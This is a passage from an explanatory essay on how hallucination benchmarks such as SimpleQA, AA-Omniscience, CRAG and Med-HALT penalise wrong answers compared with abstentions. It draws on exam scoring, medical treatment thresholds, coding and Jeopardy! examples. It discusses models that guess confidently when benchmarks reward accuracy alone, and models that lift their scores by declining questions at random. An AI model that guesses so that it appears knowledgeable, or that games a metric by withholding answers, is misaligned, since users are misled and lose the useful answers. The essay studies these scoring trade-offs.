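The SimpleQA Verified results showed that language models differ far more than these students in how often they answer, so willingness to answer can have a large effect on a penalised score. But a model's ability to spot its own errors also raises that score, and users benefit from this ability. The cautious model's withheld answers were wrong 83% of the time, against 21% for the answers it gave. A model that withheld 30 answers at random would help its users much less. The defender of accuracy is right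 that a penalised score doesn't measure only knowledge, but the ability to spot errors is also worth measuring.

### The best mark for an omission depends on test length

If the only aim is to estimate ability, the best scoring rule depends on the number of questions. Guessing adds luck to a score, but when test-takers skip questions, the score misses their partial knowledge. *Hit or Miss?* (Akyol, Key and Krishna, 2016) describes the choice of rule as a trade-off between precision and fairness.

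Direr (2025), in *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, seeks the marks for errors and omissions that minimise the average squared difference between a student's score and true ability. On a short test, a few lucky guesses can distort the result, so the best rule gives some credit for an omission and the weakest students leave questions blank. On a very long test, luck averages out and each answer adds information about partial knowledge, so the best rule deducts points for an omission, or "I don't know".

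Direr's summary of the research, *How to score a multiple choice test?*, reports that in simulations, encouraging everyone to answer becomes efficient only on tests with more than 80 questions. A test using either of the usual methods, formula scoring or a simple count of right answers, would need about 30% more questions on average to match the accuracy of the best rule. The 2025 version assumes that students dislike losing points more than they like gaining them. This makes them omit more answers on their own, so there is less need to reward omissions.

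SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified are both far longer than 80 questions. The simulations concern multiple-choice tests, so the exact number may not apply to open questions, but the reasoning supports asking models to answer everything when the aim is to estimate knowledge. It does not support using plain accuracy when some models still abstain. GPT-5-mini would have matched o4-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA by correctly answering just over 7% of the questions it left blank, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which of the two knows more.

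### A penalty of zero is also a price

Omitting the penalty is still a judgment about the harm errors do, because it treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. That may be close to the truth for coding tasks where automatic tests easily catch failed attempts, but it is wrong for a reader who copies down a false date. The College Board could ignore the harm from errors on the SAT because they affect little beyond the student's own score, whereas a chatbot's errors reach people who may act on them.

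Exams also differ from benchmarks in that a student who guesses on the SAT because the rules reward it can stop guessing afterward. If a developer selects models by accuracy and so keeps one that guesses, the model's users get those guesses. Almost all the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed also give no credit for abstaining, so a defender of accuracy can't rely on most of them to discourage hallucinations.

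### Reporting knowledge and willingness to answer separately

The objection to mixing knowledge with caution still supports reporting them as separate figures. Arnold and colleagues used a procedure that benchmark authors could adapt. Participants answered every question and marked each answer either "go for points" or "guess". Only answers marked "go for points" affected the score, but the researchers could check the guesses too. For the two models in the opening example, the procedure would give these counts:

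| Count per 100 questions | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong answers given | 40 | 15 |
| Right answers withheld | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 0 | 25 |
| All right answers, given or withheld | 60 | 60 |

The last row shows that the models know the same amount. The other rows show that by abstaining, the cautious model loses 5 right answers and avoids 25 errors, which raises its score at any penalty above 5/25 = 0.2. Readers can calculate the effect of any penalty without running the test again.

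The procedure depends on models giving a best guess when asked, and some may still refuse. The questions a model marks as guesses in a test may also differ from those it would decline to answer in ordinary use, so the benchmark would need to check both. Separate figures do not always produce a ranking. If one model knows more and another gives fewer wrong answers, ranking them requires deciding how many right answers offset one wrong answer.

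## The case for one fixed penalty

Several benchmarks use the same wrong-answer penalty, the number of right answers that offset one wrong answer, for every question and model. A common choice is a penalty of 1, which puts the confidence threshold at 50%. The result is the *net score*, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

### SimpleQA's adjustable penalty and CRAG's fixed one

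Wei and colleagues chose an F-score for SimpleQA because they thought a single summary number would be very useful even if it was imperfect. Two of their examples show how different models with similar F-scores can be. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that gets 80% of its attempts right has about the same F-score with only 19% of all questions right. Per hundred questions, the first model gives 70 wrong answers and the second about 5, so with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer they would score −40 and about +14.

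Adam Kalai, who later co-wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, pointed out the F-score's weakness to SimpleQA's developers in July 2024. The SimpleQA paper suggested an adjustable penalty as the alternative but still reported F-scores. With the paper's example penalty of 9, GPT-4o would have scored about −509 on a scale with a maximum of 100. Even with a penalty of 1, all eight models tested would have scored below zero.

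*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed penalty a few months before SimpleQA. Its 4,409 questions cover finance, sports, music, films and general topics. The benchmark tests *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system searches documents and writes its answer from what it finds. Human graders give 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for a useful answer with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Automatic grading merges the first two grades, leaving scores of 1, 0 and −1.

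Yang and colleagues penalize wrong answers because they can damage users' trust more than missing ones, but don't explain why the loss should equal the gain from a right answer. The half mark for acceptable answers also creates a second threshold. A system that can produce an acceptable answer at best scores 0.5p − (1 − p) on average, where p is the chance that the answer is acceptable. This is positive only when p is above 67%. Under automatic grading, the same answer is worth giving when p is above 50%.

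Abstaining is often the right response in this benchmark. Yang and colleagues estimate that the first five web pages found for a question contain the answer about 69% of the time, and that the full set of 50 does 85% of the time. They kept these gaps partly to test whether systems abstain when they lack the answer.

### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, adopted the formula from the SimpleQA paper and set the penalty to 1. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. Their benchmark has 6,000 short-answer questions, such as one on the heating value of coal coke. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and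 filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. Models answer without web search or other tools.

A grading model sorts the replies into four grades. Three match SimpleQA's, and the fourth is *partially correct*, for an accurate answer at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. If a model gets c of n questions right and i wrong, its score, which Jackson and colleagues called the Omniscience Index, is

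100 × (c − i)/n.

Partial answers and abstentions earn 0. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

The instructions are to give only the answer, or to make clear that the model doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". They don't give the size of the penalty, so a model can't work out the 50% threshold from them. A model that answers at 30% confidence and one that answers only at 90% could both reasonably be said to follow the instructions. When Epoch AI runs the benchmark by Haas and colleagues, it instead tells models "This is a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty.

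At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues also report a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The table combines this rate with accuracy to estimate how often four of the models were wrong.

| Model at launch | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
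| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |

A system that never answered would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest a penalty of 0.5 for a future version. A model that answers everything and is right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0. A system that never answered would still score 0, but more models would score above it because the threshold would fall to 33%.

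This suggestion would adjust the penalty to correct a ranking that looks wrong, regardless of how much harm errors do. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, then most of these models did no better on these questions than if they had declined to answer. That is less surprising given that the questions were selected to be hard.

Scores have since risen considerably. In early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 44. The score was also one of ten components of Artificial Analysis' general ranking of models, so the choice of penalty affected that ranking too. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, renaming the index "Net Score" and dropping questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude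 Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Gemini 4 Carbon is not among the three most accurate entries. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, answering 68% of questions correctly, and its net score of 46 implies that it answers 22% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and 11% hallucination rate imply that it answers about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. Per hundred questions, it gives about 9 fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and 17 fewer wrong ones. It therefore scores higher than Fable 5.1 at a penalty of 1, but would score lower at penalties below roughly 0.5.

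### Other penalties in use

Anthropic uses the net score in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied the score to SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions. The score penalizes guessing, according to the summary, which is a reason to have a penalty but not to set it at 1. On 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right, was unsure on 12.9% and got the remaining 27% wrong, for a net score of about 33.

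The size of the penalty matters when a new model answers more often than its predecessor. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 abstains less on factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error, so it added almost as many right answers as wrong ones. The comparison would therefore favor Mythos 5.1 at a much lower penalty and Mythos 5 at a much higher one.

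In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) wanted an assistant that answers from a company's documents to do so only when it is at least 80% confident, so they set the penalty at 4. They don't explain why they chose 80% over 70% or 90%, but the same product still came first when they recalculated the scores with penalties of 1, 2 and 9.

Researchers at CustomGPT.ai, who disclose their affiliation, tested three commercial RAG products and a model without retrieval on SimpleQA Verified, without giving any of them the scoring rule. At a penalty of 4, OpenAI's product averaged 0.86 points per question, Google's 0.79 and CustomGPT.ai's 0.77. The model without retrieval got more than half of the questions wrong and averaged −1.93.

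Their results also depend on which replies count as wrong. For 18 of the 1,000 questions, the documents did not contain the answer. Any answer to one of these lost 4 points, even if it was true, because the products were supposed to rely only on the documents. Over three runs, Google's product answered these questions 53 out of 54 times, and 33 of its answers were true. If Do Rosario and colleagues had counted true answers as right, Google's score would have been about 0.85, and OpenAI's lead would have shrunk from 0.07 to about 0.02 points.

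Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the lowest penalties, in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested a method that lets a model stop reasoning once it is certain enough of its answer and abstain if it never is. They scored it on 30 problems from a mathematics competition, with no penalty and with penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which they called mild, moderate and strong. Exam scoring inspired the scoring rule, but they give no reason for these values.

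For the model Phi 4, abstaining removed about 0.8 right answers and 3.8 wrong ones per test, so it raised the score at all three penalties. For DeepSeek 14B, it removed about 0.3 right answers and 0.9 wrong ones, which lowered the score slightly at the mild penalty and raised it at the other two. Whether abstaining improves DeepSeek 14B's score therefore depends on the choice of penalty, which Nogueira and colleagues did not justify.

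| Scoring rule | Penalty L | Threshold t | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA's proposed alternative | 9, as an example | 90% | The value depends on the use; none for 9 itself |
| CRAG | 1 | 50% | Wrong answers damage users' trust; none for the size |
| AA-Omniscience | 1 | 50% | Same size as the reward for a right answer |
| Net score in Anthropic's system cards | 1 | 50% | Penalizes guessing; none for the size |
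| Test of retrieval products | 4 | 80% | The assistant should answer only when at least 80% confident |
| Study of reasoning models | 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 20%, 33% and 50% | Modelled on exam scoring; none for the values |

The penalty that Nogueira and colleagues call strong equals the lowest penalty in the other rows. Only the test of retrieval products comes with a reason for the exact value of its penalty.

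### The advantages of a single value

Defenders of a fixed penalty can argue that everyone should use the same number even if it is somewhat arbitrary. Artificial Analysis had scored 86 models when it launched v1.1, and readers can compare any two of them because each wrong answer loses the same amount. If each developer chose its own penalty, a score of 40 from one and 30 from another would be little help in judging which model was better. The models must also answer the same questions, so GPT-6 Astra's 44 in September can't be compared directly with Gemini 4 Carbon's 54 in October, which came from a different question set.

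A penalty set in advance is also harder to tailor to a favored model. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked above GPT-5 (high reasoning effort), but the order reverses if the penalty is below about 0.8. An evaluator who wanted GPT-5 to rank higher could have chosen 0.5 after seeing the results and called it moderate. Similarly, Do Rosario and colleagues could have favored their employer's product, which placed third at a penalty of 4 and second at 9. They kept 4 for their main result and published the results for the other penalties beside it.

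Fixing the penalty still leaves some of this discretion, because someone has to choose the value and can revise it later. The people who suggested lowering AA-Omniscience's penalty to 0.5 had already seen how 36 models scored. But a public change to one shared rule is easier to notice than a different choice in every report.

Defenders of a fixed penalty also argue that accuracy, the usual alternative, is worse. A model that made a hundred guesses at 5% confidence would earn about 5 points under accuracy, but would lose about 90 with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer.

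This argument is persuasive when errors do substantial harm, but it does not hold for every use. If a wrong answer does a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good, the correct confidence threshold for answering is about 9%, which is closer to the 0% threshold with no penalty than to the 50% threshold with a penalty of 1. A penalty of 1 would then suppress many guesses worth having.

### Why a penalty of 1 is not neutral

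Adding a point for a right answer and subtracting a point for a wrong one places the value of no answer exactly halfway between the value of a right answer and the value of a wrong one. This is a specific position on the cost ratio, even though the scoring looks neutral. In the earlier ten-minute example, a penalty of 1 would be correct only if a wrong answer wasted 14 minutes of the user's time instead of 60.

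AA-Omniscience makes the same claim about law, health and software. A model that is 55% confident scores better on average by answering, whether the question is about a maximum drug dose or the name of a programming option. A programmer will often discover the mistake when the program fails to run, while a patient may discover it only after taking the drug.

Separate scores for each domain don't solve this problem. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. They recommend choosing a model by its results in the relevant domain. Those results reflect how much each model knows about a subject and how cautious it is in it, but they still combine the two at a threshold of 50%. A hospital and a software company would each need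 to check whether that threshold suits their work.

### Rising in the ranking by answering less

A model can also improve its net score by declining more questions. This is desirable if it declines questions it would probably get wrong, but a model with a negative score improves even by declining at random, because its answers lose points on average. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got about 39% of the questions right and 49% wrong, for a score of about −10. If it had withheld half of its answers at random, its score would have risen to about −5. Its users would have lost half of the right answers, and the model would have been no better at detecting its errors.

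By contrast, a model that scores above zero loses points if it withholds answers at random. Gemini 4 Carbon would fall from 54 to about 27 if it withheld half of its answers this way. The objection was therefore much stronger in November 2025, when almost every model scored zero or less, than it is for the current leaders.

The hallucination rate is easier to improve in this way, since a system that never answers has a rate of 0%. In early September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The next lowest was 12%. A rate of 1% means that when MiniCPM5-1B did not give the right answer, it almost always declined or gave a partial answer. A model can do this even if it can answer few questions correctly. If MiniCPM5-1B had got nothing right, its index would still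 have been about −1, well above GPT-5's score at launch but far below GPT-6 Astra's 44.

In v1.1, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a leading model, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But it is outside the top three on net score, which means it gets at most about 48% of the questions right. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks higher even though it gives wrong answers to roughly two-thirds of the questions it does not get right. At a penalty of 1, its additional right answers offset those errors.

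## The case for setting the penalty by task: medical, coding and trivia questions

Whether Claude Fable 5.1's additional right answers also make up for its errors in practice depends on how people use its answers. A nurse who acts on a wrong dose does far more harm than a reader who misremembers a film director. Advocates of setting the penalty by task therefore derive it from what a right answer (R), no answer (N) and a wrong answer (W) are worth to the person who asked, using the ratio L = (N − W)/(R − N).

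Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express these values in dollars. Their *price of error* is what an organization that uses a model would pay to avoid one wrong answer, and their *price of abstention* is what it would pay to avoid one missing answer. Call these prices E and A. If a right answer costs nothing, then R = 0, N = −A and W = −E, and the ratio becomes

L = (E − A)/A, with t = 1 − A/E.

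They suggest that an error probably costs more than $100 in a hospital's medical notes and perhaps $1 in an online shop's search. Suppose a missing answer costs the hospital $5, because someone has to write the note, and the shop 50 cents. With an error cost of $100, the hospital's penalty is then 19 and its confidence threshold is 95%. The shop's penalty is 1 and its threshold is 50%.

Zellinger and Thomson also estimate the price of a wrong diagnosis by multiplying an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. They assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, that one in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that two-thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error. About one error in 1,500 therefore leads to a lawsuit, so the average price is $333. But they introduce the estimate as about $1,000, three times that amount. If referring the case to a specialist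 costs $50, another assumption, the threshold is 85% at $333 and 95% at $1,000.

This estimate leaves out most of the harm to patients because it assigns no loss to the 1,499 in 1,500 errors that don't lead to a lawsuit, however badly they hurt someone. A benchmark author who sets the penalty by task has to decide whose losses count before estimating them, and the patient's losses could imply a much higher penalty than the hospital's.

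### The treatment threshold

Doctors have long used the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. The *treatment threshold* is the lowest probability of disease at which treating is better than not treating. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea in medicine to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer.

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. Treating is better when pB > (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

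p > H/(B + H) = 1/(1 + B/H).

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, give the example of a treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm. A doctor should give it whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. If treating is like answering and withholding treatment is like abstaining, the wrong-answer penalty is the harm divided by the benefit, or about 0.11.

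The penalty is low because withholding treatment from a sick patient is harmful. *The threshold model revisited* uses four values in the model because an untreated patient fares differently with the disease than without it. For the same reason, the two entries for abstention in Elkan's cost matrix can justifiably differ here.

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes two extremes. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. They want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, because the treatment is so toxic.

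Doctors can often run a test before deciding whether to treat a patient. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease in this case. Below the *testing threshold*, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the *test-treatment threshold*, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should run the test and base the decision on the result. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks. An AI system that can search for an answer or ask a colleague to check it has a similar middle option, which a benchmark with only three grades does not measure.

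Djulbegovic and colleagues tested whether doctors follow such thresholds. They gave 41 participants, 39 of them practicing physicians, written cases about a blood clot in the lung and about leukemia, and varied the benefits and harms of treatment. Fewer participants chose to treat when the threshold was higher, as the threshold model predicts. But a model that also included intuition and anticipated regret explained their choices better than the threshold model alone. A ratio inferred from a doctor's choices may therefore reflect the doctor's anticipated regret as well as the expected harm to the patient.

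### Reading the ratio from a decision to biopsy

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) evaluates tests and prediction models using the *threshold probability*, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor or patient would choose to act. The method derives the relative harm of false positives and missed cases from this threshold, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a missed cancer.

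Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate this with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold probability of 10%. Nine of those 10 biopsies are unnecessary, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. The penalty is therefore 1/9, as in the treatment example. A patient with young children might choose a lower threshold, and an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures a higher one. Vickers and colleagues consider any threshold above 20% unreasonable for this decision, which limits the penalty to 1/4.

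The method scores a test by its *net benefit*. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the formula as

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP is the number of sick patients the test identifies, FP is the number of healthy patients it wrongly flags, and n is the number of patients. Since t/(1 − t) equals L, this is the share of right answers minus L times the share of wrong ones, the same score as a benchmark with a wrong-answer penalty.

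Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical study in which 10% of men with a suspicious blood test have high-grade cancer. A second test identifies 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men, so among 1,000 men it finds 40 cancers and leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 40 − 90/9 = 30 cancers per 1,000 men, while the net benefit of biopsying everyone is 100 − 900/9 = 0. A doctor who worries more about missed cancers might use a threshold of 5%. The net benefit is then about 35 for the second test and about 53 for biopsying everyone, so that doctor should skip the test and biopsy everyone.

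One objection to this approach is that nobody knows the right threshold. Vickers and colleagues reply that a prediction is useless for a decision without one. If a model estimates a patient's risk at 40% and nobody can say whether that is high or low, the doctor still doesn't know whether to do the biopsy.

### A question about a drug dose

Suppose a hospital nurse asks a model for the maximum daily dose of an unfamiliar drug. If the model abstains, the nurse phones the pharmacist. Every value in the table is an assumption, including the $1 per minute for staff time.

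| What happens | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| The model gives the right dose | $0 |
| The model abstains and the nurse makes a five-minute call | −$5 |
| The model gives a wrong dose, a later check catches it and the nurse makes the call | −$5 |
| The model gives a wrong dose and it harms the patient | −$5,000 |
| Share of wrong doses that later checks miss | 1 in 10 |

A wrong answer is worth 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−5,000) = −$504.50 on average. The penalty is therefore (−5 + 504.50)/(0 + 5), or about 100, and the confidence threshold for answering is about 99%. The penalty is this high partly because a call to the pharmacist is cheap and reliable. It would be lower in an emergency with no pharmacist available.

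An author could check these numbers with the willingness-to-act method by asking pharmacists how many wrong doses they would accept per thousand answers before telling nurses to call instead. If they would accept 10, the threshold is 99%, which agrees with the estimate. If they would accept only 1, the threshold is 99.9% and the penalty is 999. With a $5 call, that penalty implies an average loss of $5,000 per wrong answer, which is what the loss would be if later checks caught no errors. The author and the pharmacists could then discuss whether the checks are that weak or whether $5,000 undervalues the harm.

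Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2023) draw on medical exams from India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States for their benchmark, *Med-HALT*. They award 1 point for a correct answer and deduct 0.25 for an incorrect one, a scheme they describe as common in medical exams. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) uses the same scoring.

If abstaining earned 0, a penalty of 0.25 would mean a model should answer whenever it was more than 20% sure, so it should give a dose it was 25% sure of. If abstaining led to a $5 call to the pharmacist, this penalty would be right only if a wrong dose cost $6.25 on average, barely more than the call. Yet Pal and colleagues warn that the accuracy of medical information can be "a matter of life or death". Their penalty is the standard correction for blind guessing on a five-option question, and they do not derive it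 from harm to patients.

The 20% threshold may not apply, because the formula in *Med-HALT* checks only whether an answer matches the reference and has no separate score for a blank. If a blank counts as a mismatch, it also loses 0.25 points, so answering is always at least as good as abstaining. The score is then 1.25 times accuracy minus 0.25, which ranks models exactly as accuracy does.

The published results fit this reading, although they use a larger scale than the formula does. In one test, models had to judge a randomly suggested answer to an exam question. Text-Davinci scored −7.6 with 16.8% accuracy, GPT-3.5 scored 33.4 with 34.2% accuracy, and Llama-2 70B scored 52.4 with 42.2% accuracy. These three points lie on a straight line, with a score of zero at 20% accuracy. The deduction therefore changed the size of the scores but not the order of the models.

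### A patch that tests can reject

A wrong piece of code can be almost harmless, because programmers usually test code before they use it. Suppose a developer asks a model for a patch, a change to a program's code, that fixes a bug. Assume the following:

- A right patch saves 60 minutes.
- A refusal loses no time.
- A wrong patch that fails the automatic tests wastes 6 minutes.
- A wrong patch that reaches customers takes 600 minutes to trace and repair.

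The penalty is 6/60 = 0.1 if the tests catch every wrong patch and 600/60 = 10 if they catch none. The table gives the values in between.

| Share of wrong patches that pass the tests | Average loss from a wrong patch | L | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 minutes | 0.10 | 9% |
| 1% | 12 minutes | 0.20 | 17% |
| 5% | 36 minutes | 0.60 | 37% |
| 10% | 65 minutes | 1.09 | 52% |
| 50% | 303 minutes | 5.05 | 83% |
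| 100% | 600 minutes | 10 | 91% |

When the tests miss 10% of wrong patches instead of none, the threshold rises from 9% to 52%, even with the same model and bug. The penalty for coding questions therefore depends on the assumed share of wrong patches that the tests miss.

A person can also review the patch, but that takes time even when the patch is right. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a framework for comparing models by cost per correct answer, includes the expert's labor in the cost of each attempt. If the tests miss 10% of wrong patches, a review takes 10 minutes, and only 1% of wrong patches get past both the tests and the reviewer, then a right patch saves 50 minutes and a wrong one loses about 22. The penalty falls from 1.09 to 0.44 and the threshold from 52% to about 30%.

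The best policy on average is to decline when the patch is less than 30% likely to be right, send it for review between 30% and about 81%, and rely on the tests alone above that, where review is not worth the developer's time. These are Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds, with code review in place of the medical test.

When they announced AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues similarly wrote that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might not work are useful in other contexts, such as coding new features. The penalty of 1 on their software questions is consistent with this, because those questions ask for facts, such as which type of error JavaScript produces when a program tries to delete a certain property. However, a programmer can often check such a fact by running a line of code.

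Programming contests penalize failed attempts lightly. The International Collegiate Programming Contest ranks teams by the number of problems they solve and breaks ties by total time. Each program that the judging system rejects adds 20 minutes to a team's time, but only if the team eventually solves the problem. The penalty therefore affects only how a team ranks against others that solved the same number of problems. A light penalty makes sense here because the judging system tests every program and nobody uses the rejected ones.

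Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether coding agents, which are models that edit files and run programs by themselves, hold back from changes they shouldn't make. One of them, *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gives agents 200 software issues that developers have already fixed, so the right response is to leave the code alone. It reports how often agents refrain from undesirable edits separately from how often they resolve real issues, which avoids having to choose a penalty.

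*DoGBench* (2026) asks agents whether a change to a program requires an update to its documentation. In its test set, 82 cases need an update and 35 do not. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each made the right decision in 95 of the 117 cases, but they made different mistakes:

| Agent's model | Needed updates it attempted | Needed updates it missed | Unneeded updates it wrote |
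|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | 17 | 5 |

If a needed update earns 1 point and an unneeded one loses points equal to the penalty, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 tie at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 0.1, GPT-5.6 Sol leads 76.2 to 64.5, and at a penalty of 5, Claude Opus 4.8 leads 40 to −12. The case for a higher penalty is that an unneeded update takes up maintainers' time in review and upkeep and creates extra work for translators, as *DoGBench* points out. Automatic tests are also unlikely to reject a superfluous paragraph, so people have to check for it.

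### Trivia and the quiz show Jeopardy!

Wrong answers to trivia questions usually do little harm. Suppose a curious reader asks SimpleQA's question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. If a right answer saves the reader 2 minutes of searching, an abstention leaves them no worse off than before, and they would give up 1 minute to avoid believing a wrong name, the penalty is 1/2 and the confidence threshold for answering is 33%. A journalist who planned to print the name would need a higher threshold.

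Quiz shows have explicit penalties. On the American show *Jeopardy!*, the first of three contestants to buzz in gains the clue's dollar value for a right answer and loses the same amount for a wrong one, after which the other two can try. In dollars, the penalty is therefore 1 times the reward, and a player who wants the highest expected score should answer when more than 50% confident.

IBM built the computer system Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, and in 2011 it faced the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter in a televised match. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) report in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* that Watson's confidence threshold for attempting an answer was close to 50% for most of a game. Some human contestants strongly objected that this was too low. Answering at 50% confidence would leave Watson's score unchanged on average, but an opponent could gain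 from a wrong answer, so Watson's position would get worse.

Tesauro and colleagues replied that staying silent was even worse, because it gave the opponents a better chance to answer. The contestants had mistakenly compared answering with Watson's position before the clue rather than its position after staying silent.

Their simulations of average human contestants give values for all three outcomes, measured in the player's chance of winning the game. For a $1,000 clue early in the game, a right answer raises this chance by about 3.25 percentage points. Staying silent lowers it by about 0.96 points, because an opponent may answer. A wrong answer lowers it by about 4.21 points, since the player loses money and the opponents can still answer. The penalty is therefore

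L = (−0.96 + 4.21)/(3.25 + 0.96) = 0.77,

and the threshold is 44%, lower than the 50% that the dollar values imply. Tesauro and colleagues still considered 50% a prudent choice for Watson. It was slightly overconfident near that level, and many of its wrong answers there would have given away the right one to its opponents.

Near the end of a game, the best threshold could change a lot. In the final round, players can bet their whole score, so a leader with more than twice the second-place score is certain to win. Tesauro and colleagues calculated Watson's threshold for a $2,000 clue, the last before that round, with the opponents at $13,000 and $6,600.

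| Watson's score | Threshold t | Implied penalty L |
|---|---|---|
| Just below $13,000 | 12% | 0.14 |
| Just above $13,000 | 65% | 1.86 |
| $23,000 | Never answer | No finite value |
| $25,000 | Answer at any confidence | 0 |

If Watson has $23,000, a right answer would take it only to $25,000, which is less than twice its closest rival's $13,000. Watson would gain almost nothing from being right and could lose from being wrong, so R − N is close to zero and the penalty has no upper limit. If Watson has $25,000, a right answer would guarantee a win, and a wrong one would leave it no worse off than not answering. W then equals N, so the penalty is zero.

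The show deducted the same amount for a wrong answer in all four situations. Watson was built to win rather than to collect the most dollars, so the official penalty often didn't reflect how much an error reduced its chance of winning. A benchmark author who copies a penalty from a quiz or an exam also adopts its assumptions about what test-takers want.

### Pricing abstention by human review

When a company uses a model to sort customer requests, it can measure the cost of abstention directly, because an employee handles each request that the model declines. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, work through such a case with Laya, a model that picks an answer from a list of options, such as categories of support ticket. They count a wrong answer as a cost of 1, a right answer as 0 and a review by a person as c. The cost ratio is therefore

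L = (1 − c)/c, with t = 1 − c.

If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the penalty is 9 and the threshold is 90%. A company with cheaper reviewers or more expensive errors would need a higher threshold.

Khan and Misri tested the model on 1,065 items, and it got 30.6% wrong. If each wrong answer costs 1, accepting every answer costs 0.306 per item, compared with 0.100 for sending every item to a person. The model's stated confidence was a poor basis for choosing between the two. When the company accepts only answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, the model answers 34% of the items and gets 16% of those wrong. The total cost is then 0.34 × 0.16 + 0.66 × 0.1, or about 0.120 per item, which is more than sending every item to a person.

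Khan and Misri then recalibrated the model to make its stated confidence more accurate. At the same 90% threshold, it answered 29% of the items with an error rate of 5.8%, for a cost of about 0.088. When they instead used the threshold that had minimized costs on other items, recalibration reduced the cost from 0.103 to 0.090. A well-chosen penalty reduced costs only when the confidence scores were accurate enough to act on.

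The exact savings may not carry over to a real company, because a language model wrote both the items and the reference answers. The cost model also assumes that human reviewers make no mistakes. If they got 5% of the items wrong, each review would cost 0.15 instead of 0.10, and the threshold would fall to 85%. Even so, this example involves less guesswork than the drug-dose question, because a company can measure how long reviews take and how often reviewers are wrong.

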